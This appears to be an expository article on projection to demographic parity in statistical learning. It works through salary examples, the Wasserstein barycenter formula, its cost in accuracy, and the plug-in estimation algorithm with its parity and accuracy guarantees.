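# Projection to demographic parity in statistical learning: how it works, what it costs and what the criterion misses

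## Predictors, groups and the definition of demographic parity

A statistical model satisfies demographic parity when its predictions about people have the same distribution in every group, for instance among women and among men. Models trained only for accuracy usually fail this condition because the groups differ in the data. Projection to demographic parity replaces an accurate predictor with the closest one that meets the condition. The idea comes from Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*. They call a predictor that meets the condition "fair", as most technical papers do. "Satisfies parity" is the safer phrase, because whether parity is fair is a moral question that a definition can't settle.

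A firm might set its salary offers with a model that reads an applicant's CV and predicts what the market would pay that person. Two thirds of the applicants belong to group A and the rest to group B. The predictions average $60,000 for group A and $42,000 for group B. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) use a similar example in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* and point out that the market salaries may themselves be discriminatory. If so, a model that predicts the market accurately can still pass an unjust pay gap on to the next round of hires.

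### Outcomes, features and risk

The outcome Y is the quantity to predict, here the market salary. The features X are whatever the model knows about the applicant apart from the group: skills, experience, schooling. The sensitive attribute S is the variable that divides people into groups, and p_s is the share of people in group s, so p_A is 2/3 and p_B is 1/3. A predictor g takes the features, and perhaps the group, and returns a number. Its risk is its expected squared error:

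R(g) = E[(Y − g(X, S))²]

Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones, and it also fixes which prediction is best. Suppose three applicants from the same group have identical CVs, and the market pays them 40, 50 and 90. A prediction of 60, their average, gives squared errors of 400, 100 and 900, or about 467 per person. A prediction of 50, the middle value, gives about 567. No number does better than the average. The best unconstrained predictor is therefore the average outcome among people with the same features in the same group:

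η(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s]

Every other predictor has a risk equal to that of η plus its own average squared distance from η:

R(g) = R(η) + E[(η(X, S) − g(X, S))²]

The first term is noise that no predictor can remove. So under squared error, the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity is the one closest to η, which is why it can be found by projection.

### Ranks and quantiles

Comparing two groups' predictions means comparing their whole distributions, and ranks and quantiles are convenient for this. Each row of the table represents a fifth of each group.

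| Rank within the group | Predicted salary, group A | Predicted salary, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 28 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 56 |

The distribution function F_s turns a score into a rank, where F_s(t) is the share of group s with a prediction of t or lower. Three fifths of group A have a prediction of 60 or lower, so F_A(60) = 0.6. The quantile function Q_s turns a rank back into a score; for example, Q_B(0.6) = 42. Together, the two functions match people of equal rank across groups, so an applicant from A with a prediction of 60 is matched to an applicant from B with a prediction of 42. Similar scores can also correspond to very different ranks, since a prediction of 50 is below average in A but 49 is higher than most predictions in B.

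### Parity for yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the firm interviews everyone whose prediction reaches 50. It then interviews four fifths of group A and one fifth of group B. For a yes-or-no decision, demographic parity simply requires equal selection rates:

P(g = 1 | S = A) = P(g = 1 | S = B)

The ratio of the two rates, here 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25, shows how far a decision falls short of demographic parity. Computer scientists call this ratio disparate impact, a term from American law for selection practices that look neutral but have widely different results for different groups. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court stopped a company from hiring on the basis of intelligence tests and high school diplomas. Both correlated with race, and it did not matter that the company had no explicit racial rule.

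US regulators use a rule of thumb for the ratio called the four-fifths rule. A selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). This is looser than parity, which requires a ratio of 1. A low ratio also does not prove a violation. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), who turned the rule into a formula for data sets in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, note that employers can defend a disparity as a business necessity and that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula". The rule's official standing is uncertain. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are very probably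 the 1978 guidelines that contain the rule.

The four-fifths threshold is also used as a measure independently of the regulation. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes computing a single parity figure on a test set and comparing it with a fixed threshold, such as four fifths, as standard practice. The figure is very noisy when groups are small. If a firm selects five of ten applicants from one group and four of ten from another, the ratio is 0.8. Selecting one fewer applicant from the second group lowers it to 0.6. Ferrara finds that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

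The ratio also depends heavily on the firm's cut-off, even when the predictions stay the same. At a cut-off of 60, the firm interviews nobody from B and the ratio is 0. At 40, the ratio is 0.6. At 35, the firm interviews all of A and four fifths of B. The ratio is then exactly 0.8, which passes under the regulation's wording ("less than") but fails under the formula that Feldman and colleagues give first.

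### Parity for scores

For a score such as a predicted salary, parity has to hold at every possible cut-off. This means the two groups' distribution functions must be identical, with F_A(t) = F_B(t) for every t. Chzhen and colleagues write the same condition as a distance, requiring the largest gap between the two functions over all t to be zero. In the salary table, the largest gap is 0.6. It occurs, for example, at a prediction of 49, where 80% of group B but only 20% of group A are at or below that level.

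In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave an earlier definition that covers outcomes of any kind, including non-numerical ones such as the 66 market segments into which an advertising network sorted web users. Their definition, called statistical parity, compares the groups' whole distributions over outcomes and allows a tolerance, which is zero for exact parity. Under exact parity, members of both groups are equally likely to land in any given set of outcomes, and the outcome carries no information about the group. If the salary predictions satisfied parity, two thirds of the people at every salary level would come from A, just as in the applicant pool, and a recruiter who saw only the prediction could guess the group no better than someone who had not seen it.

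Le Gouic and colleagues describe a weaker condition that limits how much the group averages may vary. In its strictest version, the averages must be equal. The firm could meet that version by adding 18 to every prediction in group B, which would bring both groups' averages to 60. But group A's predictions would still be more spread out than group B's.

| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected, original predictions | Group B selected, after adding 18 |
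|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 80% | 40% | 100% |
| 60 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 75 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The shift equalizes the groups' selection rates at a cut-off of 60. At 75, the cut-off for the best-paid jobs, still no one in group B is selected, and at 45 group A has the lower selection rate. The shift reduces the largest gap between the groups' distribution functions from 0.6 to 0.2 but does not achieve demographic parity.

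Equal rates at a single cut-off can be weaker still. Suppose the firm knows that an auditor will check pass rates at the cut-off of 60. It could raise the top three predictions in group B from 42, 49 and 56 to 60, 61 and 62, and leave the other two alone. Three fifths of each group would then pass, but the average in B would be only about 49, and nobody in B would get a prediction above 62. The disparity would return if the firm used the same scores to set pay, or raised the cut-off because it had fewer vacancies. If the full distributions match, any decision that depends on the score alone has equal rates in both groups.

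### Two criteria that look at the outcome

The definition of demographic parity does not use the true outcome Y. Two of the criteria that do use Y matter for what follows.

Equalized odds holds when, among people with the same true outcome, predictions have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means that false positive rates and false negative rates are each equal across groups, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains.

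A predictor is calibrated within groups when, in each group, the people with a given score have an average outcome equal to that score. If such a predictor gives a score of 50 to some applicants in A and some in B, the market pays both sets of applicants 50 on average. The predictor η has this property by construction.

Demographic parity generally conflicts with both criteria when base rates differ, that is, when a larger share of one group than of another has a positive outcome.

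### Where the criterion came from, and where to apply it

Demographic parity entered machine learning as a response to bad training data. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, observed that a classifier trained on data with undesirable dependencies reproduces them in its predictions. They posed the problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute, and offered two solutions. Dwork and colleagues then gave statistical parity its general definition, but argued that it is not enough by itself. Feldman and colleagues connected the idea to the four-fifths rule.

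There are three places to intervene. One is the data. Feldman and colleagues rewrite each feature so that its distribution is the same in every group while people keep their rank within their own group. In their invented illustration, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The rewritten scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 both end up with 625, because each was two standard deviations above the average of their own group. (The paper puts them at the 95th percentile; on a normal curve they are nearer the 98th.)

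A second place to intervene is training. An engineer can add a penalty for discriminatory results to the quantity that the model minimizes. Feldman and colleagues cite work by Kamishima and colleagues in which accuracy fell as discrimination fell. The third place is the output, where post-processing changes a finished model's predictions without retraining it. Projection to parity is a form of post-processing, so it can start from any predictor.

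### Why leaving out the sensitive attribute is not enough

Deleting the group from the inputs is much simpler and makes the predictor group-blind. The predictions may still depend on the group, because other features can be proxies for it.

Suppose the firm's model uses only the district where an applicant lives. Four fifths of group A live in the north and four fifths of group B in the south. The market pays northerners 66 on average and southerners 36, whatever their group, so the best group-blind predictor gives every northerner 66 and every southerner 36. Although the predictor ignores group, the average prediction is still 60 for group A and 42 for group B, and a cut-off of 50 still selects 80% of A and 20% of B.

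Feldman and colleagues turned this observation into a test of how well someone could guess the group from the remaining features. They use the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates within the two groups. Coin-flipping gives 0.5. Guessing from the district gives 0.2, since the guess is wrong for a fifth of each group. Let β be the share of the disadvantaged group that a decision selects. They prove that if the decision's ratio is 0.8 or lower, someone can guess the group from the decision alone with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8. With β at 0.2, that is 0.475. Hence if even the best possible guess from the features has a higher balanced error rate than this, no decision that uses those features and selects that share of the disadvantaged group can violate the four-fifths rule. The test is much less useful when selection is rare. With β at 0.02, the threshold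 is 0.4975, and distinguishing that from coin-flipping would take a huge amount of data.

Many US courts use a tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, COMPAS does not base its predictions on race. Yet in 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. This finding concerns equalized odds, not demographic parity, but it does show that omitting race did not guarantee equal error rates across groups.

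Ignoring the attribute also makes the problem harder to detect, because computing F_A and F_B requires knowing who belongs to which group. Building a predictor that satisfies parity requires the same information, even if the law limits the finished predictor's use of group-specific scores.

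## Finding the closest predictor that satisfies demographic parity

Suppose the firm knows η exactly and may use an applicant's group when it predicts. To get the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity, it finds the rank of the applicant's predicted salary within the applicant's own group, looks up the predicted salary at that rank in every group, and averages these salaries, weighting each group by its population share. An applicant from B with a prediction of 42 is at rank 0.6, where the predictions are 60 in A and 42 in B. With weights of two thirds for A and one third for B, the average is 54. An applicant from A with a prediction of 60 has the same rank and also gets 54.

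| Rank within the group | Group A before | Group B before | Both groups after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 28 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 35 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 42 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 49 | 63 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 56 | 72 |

Every cut-off now selects the same share of each group, as the table shows. Le Gouic and colleagues and Chzhen and colleagues independently proved in 2020 that no other predictor with this property is more accurate. Both proofs use optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement.

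### From extra risk to distance

The extra risk of a predictor g, R(g) − R(η), is its average squared distance from η. When one expands the square in R(g), the cross term is zero because, among people with the same features in the same group, η's errors average to zero and the difference between η and g is constant. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2023) describes the total error as two projection losses, one from predicting the outcome with the available inputs, which is present with or without parity, and one from making the prediction independent of the group.

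The firm can now compare two candidate predictors without knowing the true outcomes. It only needs to know how far each one moves people from their original scores.

### Pairing old scores with new ones

If a predictor g satisfies parity, its predictions have the same distribution, ν, in both groups. Let μ_s be the distribution of η in group s. Within each group, g pairs old scores from μ_s with new scores from ν, and many pairings are possible.

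Some ways of satisfying parity change the scores much more than others. The table pairs the lowest old score in B with the lowest new score, the next lowest with the next lowest, and so on, which gives an average squared change of 152 in B. The firm could also assign the same five new scores in reverse, so that the applicant with 28 gets 72 and the applicant with 56 gets 36. Parity would still hold, because the distribution of new scores in B would be the same, but the average squared change would be 656.

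The squared Wasserstein distance W²(μ_s, ν) is by definition the smallest average squared change that any pairing of the two distributions can achieve. Whatever g does inside the groups, it therefore cannot beat

R(g) − R(η) ≥ Σ_s p_s W²(μ_s, ν)

On the real line, the cheapest pairing always keeps people in order. Xu and Strohmer illustrate this with two tiny groups, one with scores 1 and 4 and the other with scores 2 and 3. Matching 1 with 2 and 4 with 3 gives squared gaps of 1 and 1. Crossing the pairs, so that 1 goes with 3 and 4 goes with 2, gives 4 and 4. The same thing happens with any numbers. If a < a′ and b < b′, the crossed pairs cost more than the ordered ones by

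(a − b′)² + (a′ − b)² − (a − b)² − (a′ − b′)² = 2(a′ − a)(b′ − b)

which is positive. So one can take any pairing, uncross the crossed pairs, and end up with a cheaper pairing that matches equal ranks. The distance is then the average squared gap between two quantile functions:

W²(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ (Q_μ(u) − Q_ν(u))² du

Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) prove a more general version in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*. If a predictor's new scores within a group don't follow the order of the original scores, sorting them into that order leaves their distribution unchanged and never increases the loss. The result covers squared error and other losses for which higher original scores call for higher predictions.

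If no two people in a group have the same original score, the firm can carry out the ordered pairing with an ordinary function that gives the person at rank u the score Q_ν(u). This predictor reaches the lower bound, so the firm only has to choose ν.

### Choosing the common distribution

The best ν minimizes the weighted sum Σ_s p_s W²(μ_s, ν). This minimizer is the Wasserstein barycenter of the groups' distributions, the analogue of a center of mass for distributions instead of points.

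In most settings barycenters are hard to compute. On the line the problem falls apart into one small problem per rank, as Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, show for squared error and many other losses. At rank 0.6, the firm needs the number q that minimizes

(2/3)(60 − q)² + (1/3)(42 − q)²

The solution is the weighted average, 54, for the same reason that an average was the best prediction for three applicants with identical CVs. The same calculation at every rank gives

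Q_ν(u) = Σ_t p_t Q_t(u)

Although the firm chose each value separately, together the values form a valid quantile function, which must never decrease as the rank rises. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) proves this from the fact that each group's quantile function never decreases, so a sum of them with positive weights never decreases either. *Characterization of barycenters in the Wasserstein space by averaging optimal transport maps* (2012) adds that the barycenter on the line exists and is unique. For samples of equal size, the recipe in *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) amounts to sorting each sample and averaging the points in the same position, which is how the salary table works.

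Averaging the groups' quantile functions gives a different distribution from pooling their predictions. The pooled salary predictions take ten values between 28 and 80, while the barycenter takes five values between 36 and 72.

### The formula and its cost

Putting the pieces together gives the projection of η:

g*(x, s) = Σ_t p_t Q_t(F_s(η(x, s)))

In the formula, η gives the original score, F_s converts it to a rank within the person's own group, and each Q_t gives the score at that rank in group t. The formula then averages these scores using the weights p_t. Le Gouic and colleagues describe the steps using F_s and Q_t as mapping each person's prediction to a counterpart in every other group. With two groups, Chzhen and colleagues write the result as a weighted average of the person's own market salary, with weight p_s, and the counterpart's, with weight 1 − p_s.

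The extra risk is exactly the value of the barycenter problem:

R(g*) − R(η) = min_ν Σ_s p_s W²(μ_s, ν)

With two groups this simplifies. At each rank, the score in A moves by p_B times the gap between the groups and the score in B moves by p_A times the gap. Squaring these moves and weighting them by group size gives p_A p_B² + p_B p_A², which is just p_A p_B, so

R(g*) − R(η) = p_A p_B W²(μ_A, μ_B)

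In the salary example, the gaps between the groups are 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24, and their squares average 342. Multiplying by 2/9 gives an extra risk of 76. The firm could also satisfy parity by predicting 54 for everyone, but the extra risk would then be 238.

The formula gives the smallest loss of accuracy that parity requires, at least when η is known. This is useful because many methods for enforcing parity come with a measured loss of accuracy on some data set, and that measurement alone doesn't show how much of the loss comes from parity and how much from the method.

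### Why the result satisfies parity

Parity follows from what a rank is. Thirty percent of group A have a rank of 0.3 or lower within A, and thirty percent of group B have a rank of 0.3 or lower within B. The same goes for every other percentage. In symbols, when scores have no ties,

P(F_s(η(X, S)) ≤ u | S = s) = u for every u between 0 and 1 and every group s

The rank has a uniform distribution in every group, however different the original scores were. The projection applies one fixed function, Σ_t p_t Q_t, to everyone's rank, so its outputs also have the same distribution in every group.

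Feng and colleagues note that any quantile function of the rank satisfies parity. For example, a firm that paid everyone $30,000 plus $400 for each percentile of rank within the group would also satisfy it, though its predictions would be less accurate. The firm can therefore search for the quantile function with the lowest risk without imposing parity as a separate constraint. If it starts from some other predictor f, even a poor one, and uses f's own ranks and quantiles, the result still satisfies parity. That result is the closest such predictor to f, but it may be some distance from the best one.

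The guarantee also holds regardless of why the groups differ. Predictions in B may be lower because employers discriminate, because applicants in B have fewer years of experience, or because they live where wages are low. The formula uses only the distributions and the population shares, so it gives the same result in each case. This is convenient for a firm that cannot determine the cause, but it makes the projection a blunt remedy for discrimination, because it would remove the whole gap even if discrimination caused only half of it.

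### Two groups with normal scores

Real scores come closer to a smooth curve than to five steps, so consider a second example. Group A has 70% of the population, and its scores follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. Group B has 30%, with mean 40 and standard deviation 8. If z(u) is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution, then

Q_A(u) = 50 + 10 z(u)

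Q_B(u) = 40 + 8 z(u)

0.7 Q_A(u) + 0.3 Q_B(u) = 47 + 9.4 z(u)

The common distribution is therefore also normal, with mean 47 and standard deviation 9.4. A score of 60 in A is one standard deviation above that group's mean, and so is a score of 48 in B. Both become 47 + 9.4, or 56.4.

| Standard deviations from the group's mean | Group A before | Group B before | Both after | Change in A | Change in B |
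|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40 | 32 | 37.6 | −2.4 | +5.6 |
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 47.0 | −3.0 | +7.0 |
| +1 | 60 | 48 | 56.4 | −3.6 | +8.4 |
| +2 | 70 | 56 | 65.8 | −4.2 | +9.8 |

For two normal distributions, the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared gap between the means plus the squared gap between the standard deviations. Here that is 100 + 4. The extra risk is

0.7 × 0.3 × (100 + 4) = 0.21 × 104 = 21.84

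The square root of this is about 4.7, the typical distance, in points, by which the projection moves a score.

The extra risk of 21.84 also equals the drop in the variance of the scores across the whole population, from 110.2 before the projection to 9.4², or 88.36, after it. The two are equal because the projection replaces the original scores of A and B at each rank with their average, and the extra risk is exactly the variation that this removes. The people who get a score of 56.4 have an average outcome of 56.4 overall, but the average is 60 for those in A and 48 for those in B, so a score no longer means the same thing in both groups.

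### Order, averages and who moves furthest

The projection never reverses the order of two people in the same group. F_s and the averaged quantile function are both nondecreasing, so the person with the higher original score can't receive the lower new one. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, call this property "particularly attractive" and note that earlier work on classification called it "rational ordering".

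The order of people in different groups can change. In the normal example, someone in A moves from 55 to 51.7 and someone in B moves from 48 to 56.4, so the person with the lower predicted outcome now has the higher score. Some reversals are unavoidable here, because a rule that ranked everybody by η would still give A higher scores than B overall, which violates demographic parity.

The projection doesn't change the overall mean, a property Chzhen and Schreuder call average stability. The original mean is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 47, and both groups have a mean of 47 afterwards. If the firm with the salary table hired all the applicants at their predicted salaries, its total payroll would be the same with or without the projection.

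Scores change more in the smaller group, B. At every rank, the change in B is 7/3 times the size of the change in A, the ratio of 0.7 to 0.3. Risk depends on the squares of these changes, which average 9.36 in A and 50.96 in B. Group B therefore accounts for 70% of the extra risk, although it has only 30% of the people. With three or more groups, size alone does not determine how much a group's scores change. A small group's scores hardly change if they are already close to the weighted average.

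The projection can also raise some scores and lower others within the same group, rather than raising one group and lowering the other. In Xu and Strohmer's example, the groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} have the same mean. With equal weights, 1 and 2 both become 1.5, and 3 and 4 both become 3.5. This moves the first group's scores closer together and the second group's further apart.

### The salaries of a matched pair

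Chzhen and colleagues also ask what parity does to the total pay of two matched people, one from each group with the same rank. Suppose the market pays them a and b. After the projection, each earns p_A a + p_B b. The change in their combined pay is

Δ = 2(p_A a + p_B b) − (a + b) = (p_A − p_B)(a − b)

The formula in the paper has a misprint in its last term. If the larger group is better paid at that rank, the pair costs more after the projection. In the salary table, the applicants with 60 and 42 together cost 102 before the projection and 108 after it.

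Chzhen and colleagues describe Δ as the extra money that the employer has to pay to satisfy parity. That is right for the pair but misleading for the firm, because group A has twice as many applicants as group B. For each applicant in B who goes from 42 to 54, two in A go from 60 to 54, so the gain of 12 and the two losses of 6 cancel out. The employer would pay more only if it hired equal numbers from both groups while still using weights of two thirds and one third.

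### Weights other than population shares

The population shares enter the formula because ordinary risk counts every person once. Chzhen and Schreuder allow other weights and discuss two alternatives. With equal weights, both groups move halfway. With weights inversely proportional to group size, the larger group moves most of the way towards the smaller. In the normal example, the three choices give these results:

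| Weights for A and B | Common mean | Common standard deviation | Extra ordinary risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares, 0.7 and 0.3 | 47 | 9.4 | 21.84 |
| Equal, 0.5 and 0.5 | 45 | 9.0 | 26.00 |
| Inverse, 0.3 and 0.7 | 43 | 8.6 | 38.48 |

All three weightings satisfy parity exactly. They differ in how much an error about a member of each group counts, and in which group's scores most influence the common distribution. Chzhen and Schreuder leave the choice to practitioners and to the social considerations of the application. Moving from population shares to inverse weights lowers the average score by four points. A bank might accept that drop in credit scores, but employees would notice it if the predictions set their pay.

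### A set with holes in it

Projection usually works best on convex sets. A set is convex if every average of its members is also a member. A convex set has at most one closest point to any given point, and a search that keeps getting closer can't get stuck somewhere that only looks best from nearby. The set of predictors that satisfy parity is generally not convex. Consider four applicants and two predictors:

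| Applicant | Predictor f | Predictor h | Average of f and h |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Second in A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| First in B | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Second in B | 60 | 40 | 50 |

Both f and h satisfy parity, since each predictor gives 40 to half of each group and 60 to the other half. Their average violates parity because it gives everyone in B a 50 and nobody in A a 50.

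This example adapts one from *On the nonconvexity of some push-forward constraints* (De Lara, Deronzier and colleagues, 2024), which proves that the same problem arises whenever the inputs have densities that differ between the two groups. As a result, no convex training penalty can be zero when a predictor satisfies parity and positive otherwise. Such a penalty would be zero for f and for h, so convexity would force it to be zero for their average too, which violates parity. Engineers can get convexity back by changing the condition, for example by requiring only that the average prediction be the same in both groups.

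The projection avoids the difficulty by working with quantile functions. The average of f and h breaks parity because they rank the two applicants in B in opposite orders. If the firm considers only predictors that keep the order of η within each group, each candidate is one quantile function of the rank, shared by all groups. The average of two such functions is another one, so the candidates form a convex set. This restriction doesn't raise the minimum loss, since sorting predictions to match the order of η within each group never increases the loss. Wang and colleagues show that the problem in quantile functions is convex whenever the expected loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error is.

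### Tied scores and lotteries

The argument so far requires scores without ties, but ties are common when a model has few inputs. For example, the earlier model that uses only an applicant's district gives a score of 66 to the north, where four fifths of A live, and 36 to the south, where four fifths of B live. Southerners in B have rank 0.8, which corresponds to 66 in A and 36 in B, so the formula gives them 56. Southerners in A have rank 0.2 and stay at 36. Northerners stay at 66 in both groups. The result fails to satisfy parity because most of B scores 56 and nobody in A does.

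Because 80% of A share one score, a deterministic function has to map them all to the same value. De Lara and colleagues illustrate this with a single point mass, which no deterministic function can split in two. Le Gouic and colleagues therefore let the predictor draw each person's counterparts at random when scores are tied. In effect, northerners in A occupy all the ranks from 0.2 to 1, and each draws one of these ranks at random.

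| Applicants | Share of their group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, north | 80% | 66 | 56 with probability 3/4, 66 with probability 1/4 |
| A, south | 20% | 36 | 36 |
| B, north | 20% | 66 | 66 |
| B, south | 80% | 36 | 36 with probability 1/4, 56 with probability 3/4 |

In both groups, 20% now have a score of 36, 60% have 56 and 20% have 66. The extra risk is 120. Without a lottery, the firm can satisfy parity in only two ways. It can give everyone the same score, which adds at least 216 to the risk. Or it can give one score to the northerners in A and the southerners in B, and another to everyone else. The best scores for this are 56 and 46 respectively, which add 200 to the risk and rank B's southerners above B's northerners.

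Lotteries are also hard to avoid in small samples. If there are five applicants in A and four in B, all with different records, a result by De Lara and colleagues implies that a deterministic predictor can achieve exact parity among these nine people only by giving them all the same score. Parity requires each score to go to the same fraction of both groups, and the only fractions possible in both a group of five and a group of four are zero and one.

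A lottery may be hard to defend to the people it affects, because a random draw can leave two northerners in A with identical records ten points apart. The draws matter much less when ties are rare, and in estimation a tiny amount of random noise is enough to break the ties.

### The fairness profile

Much of the derivation is not specific to parity. Le Gouic and colleagues define the fairness profile of a predictor as the list of its score distributions, one for each group. Parity requires these distributions to be identical. Other fairness conditions allow them to differ. One limits how much the group averages may vary, and another limits the ratio of selection rates for yes-or-no decisions.

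They call a class of predictors profile complete if membership depends only on the profile, so that a predictor with the same profile as a member is a member too. For any such class, and for scores with densities, the lowest possible extra risk is

inf Σ_s p_s W²(μ_s, ν_s)

where ν_s is the new distribution in group s and the search runs over all profiles that the condition allows. The groups may now have different new distributions, and if the condition allows some slack, the result can be partial parity at a lower cost. Inside each group the firm still keeps people in order, just as before. Le Gouic and colleagues did not work out how to find the best profile for conditions other than parity.

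In the normal example, the smallest adjustment that equalizes the averages subtracts 3 points from everyone in A and adds 7 points to everyone in B. The mean squared change in predictions is 0.21 × 100, or 21, compared with 21.84 for full parity. Matching the spreads as well adds only 0.84, so a firm that has already accepted equal averages would avoid very little further change by stopping there, at least when the groups' distributions have similar shapes.

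Equalized odds falls outside this framework because it depends on the true outcome. The salary predictor that assigns B's new scores in reverse order has the same profile as the projection, but among people in B with the same true outcome, its predictions can have a different distribution from the projection's.

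## Estimating the projection from data

In practice the firm does not know η. It has to estimate the predictor, each group's distribution and quantile functions, and the population shares from records of past applicants. Only the predictor requires labeled data, from people whose outcomes the firm has observed. The other quantities depend only on features and group membership, so the firm can also estimate them from unlabeled data, such as records of applicants whose market salaries it never learned. Unlabeled data is usually much easier to collect.

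### The plug-in algorithm

Chzhen and colleagues replace each unknown in the projection formula with an estimate, which statisticians call a plug-in method. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Train any model f̂ on the labeled data.
2. Take a separate unlabeled sample from each group, with N_s people from group s, and score everyone with the model.
3. Add a tiny random number to every score, drawn uniformly between −σ and σ. The paper suggests a σ of about 0.00001.
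4. Split each group's scores into two halves and sort both. One half gives the estimated distribution function F̂_s and the other gives the estimated quantile function Q̂_s.
5. Score a new person from group s, add noise again, and use F̂_s to find the person's rank.
6. Look up the score at that rank in every group and average these scores, using the estimated shares p̂_t as weights.

As a formula, with ε for the new person's noise:

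ĝ(x, s) = Σ_t p̂_t Q̂_t(F̂_s(f̂(x, s) + ε))

Suppose the model predicts 42 for a new applicant from B. The half of B's sample used for ranks contains the scores 27, 36, 41, 50 and 55. Three of the five are no higher than 42, so the applicant's rank is 0.6. In the halves used for quantiles, the score at rank 0.6 is 61 for A and 43 for B. The new prediction is the average of these two scores, weighted by the groups' estimated shares of two thirds and one third, which is 55. The exact projection would give 54.

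The algorithm is cheap to run. It sorts the scores once, and after that each new person needs only a search through a sorted list. (The paper's pseudocode uses the person's insertion position in the list instead of the rank in the formula. For someone who outscores the whole sample, this can point past the end of the list, so it is safer to program the formula.)

The noise has a large effect only when scores are tied. In the earlier model that uses only an applicant's district, it spreads tied applicants over different ranks, which carries out the lottery that parity requires. A random difference of about a cent determines whether a southerner in B gets $36,000 or $56,000. Because the algorithm draws new noise for each prediction, the same applicant might get a higher figure if the prediction were run again.

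### Two guarantees of parity

Chzhen and colleagues prove two limits on how far the estimated predictor can be from parity. Both hold for any distribution of the data and any model, including one that predicts salaries from shoe size. Let N be the number of unlabeled people in the smaller of the two groups' samples, counted before the split. The first guarantee is that, for every cut-off t,

|P(ĝ ≤ t | S = A) − P(ĝ ≤ t | S = B)| ≤ 2/(N + 2)

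If the two samples are the same size, the difference is exactly zero, but only on average over all the samples the firm might have drawn and over new applicants.

The proof uses only the order of the scores. Suppose the firm ranks each applicant from B against four other people from B. A new applicant is a fifth draw from the same distribution, so she is equally likely to come first, second, third, fourth or fifth, whatever that distribution is. If the firm also ranks each applicant from A against four others from A, the two groups' ranks have identical distributions. If it uses nine people for A, there are ten possible positions instead of five, so the distributions don't match exactly, which causes the small difference. Splitting the sample matters because the function that turns ranks into scores must not depend on the people who determine the ranks.

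However, the firm draws only one sample. If the people it happens to draw from B have unusually low scores, later applicants from B will get ranks that are too high, and B will end up with higher predictions than A. Another sample might produce the opposite error. The two errors cancel in the first guarantee, but a firm that has drawn the first sample is stuck with it. The second guarantee therefore fixes the data, finds the largest gap between the groups' distribution functions for the resulting predictor, and only then averages over samples:

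E[ sup_t |P(ĝ ≤ t | S = A, data) − P(ĝ ≤ t | S = B, data)| ] ≤ 6/√(N + 1)

| People in the smaller sample (N) | First guarantee | Second guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.054 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |

The second column of bounds is the relevant one for the firm. With 35 people the bound is useless, since no gap can exceed 1, and a bound of 0.05 requires about 14,400 people in the smaller group. The bound is cautious, though. The standard large-sample formula for the gap between two empirical distribution functions gives an average gap of about 0.08 for two groups of 500 people each, and less than 0.02 for two groups of 10,000 each.

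The same estimator also works when a firm wants parity only above some threshold, for instance among the highest scores. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) splits the sample and adds noise in the same way, and proves a bound that again holds for any distribution and shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's expected sample size.

### The accuracy guarantee

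Getting close to the best predictor that satisfies parity, g*, is a separate matter, and it requires assumptions. Let K be the number of groups and M the total number of unlabeled people. Chzhen and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, the average absolute difference between ĝ and g* is no larger than the largest of three terms:

b_n^(−1/2), Σ_s p_s N_s^(−1/2) and √(K/M)

The first is the error of the original model, trained on n labeled people, where b_n measures how quickly the model improves with more data. The second comes from not knowing the groups' score distributions, and the third from not knowing the population shares. Unlabeled data can shrink the last two, so when the firm has plenty of it, the original model's error dominates.

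One assumption is that, at almost every point, the probability that the original model misses η by more than δ falls at least as fast as exp(−C b_n δ²) for some constant C. Linear regression and nearest-neighbor methods can meet this condition in suitable settings. The other assumption is that, within each group, the density of η lies between two positive constants over its range.

The lower limit on the density is more restrictive than the upper limit. Where scores are sparse, as among the highest salaries, neighbors in rank can be far apart in pay, so a small error in someone's rank causes a large error in the prediction. The lower limit prevents this, but it also excludes normal distributions, whose density approaches zero in the tails. Chzhen and colleagues consider this a strong assumption and believe a much milder condition on the tails would be enough. They think the upper limit, which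 excludes ties in η, is probably necessary.
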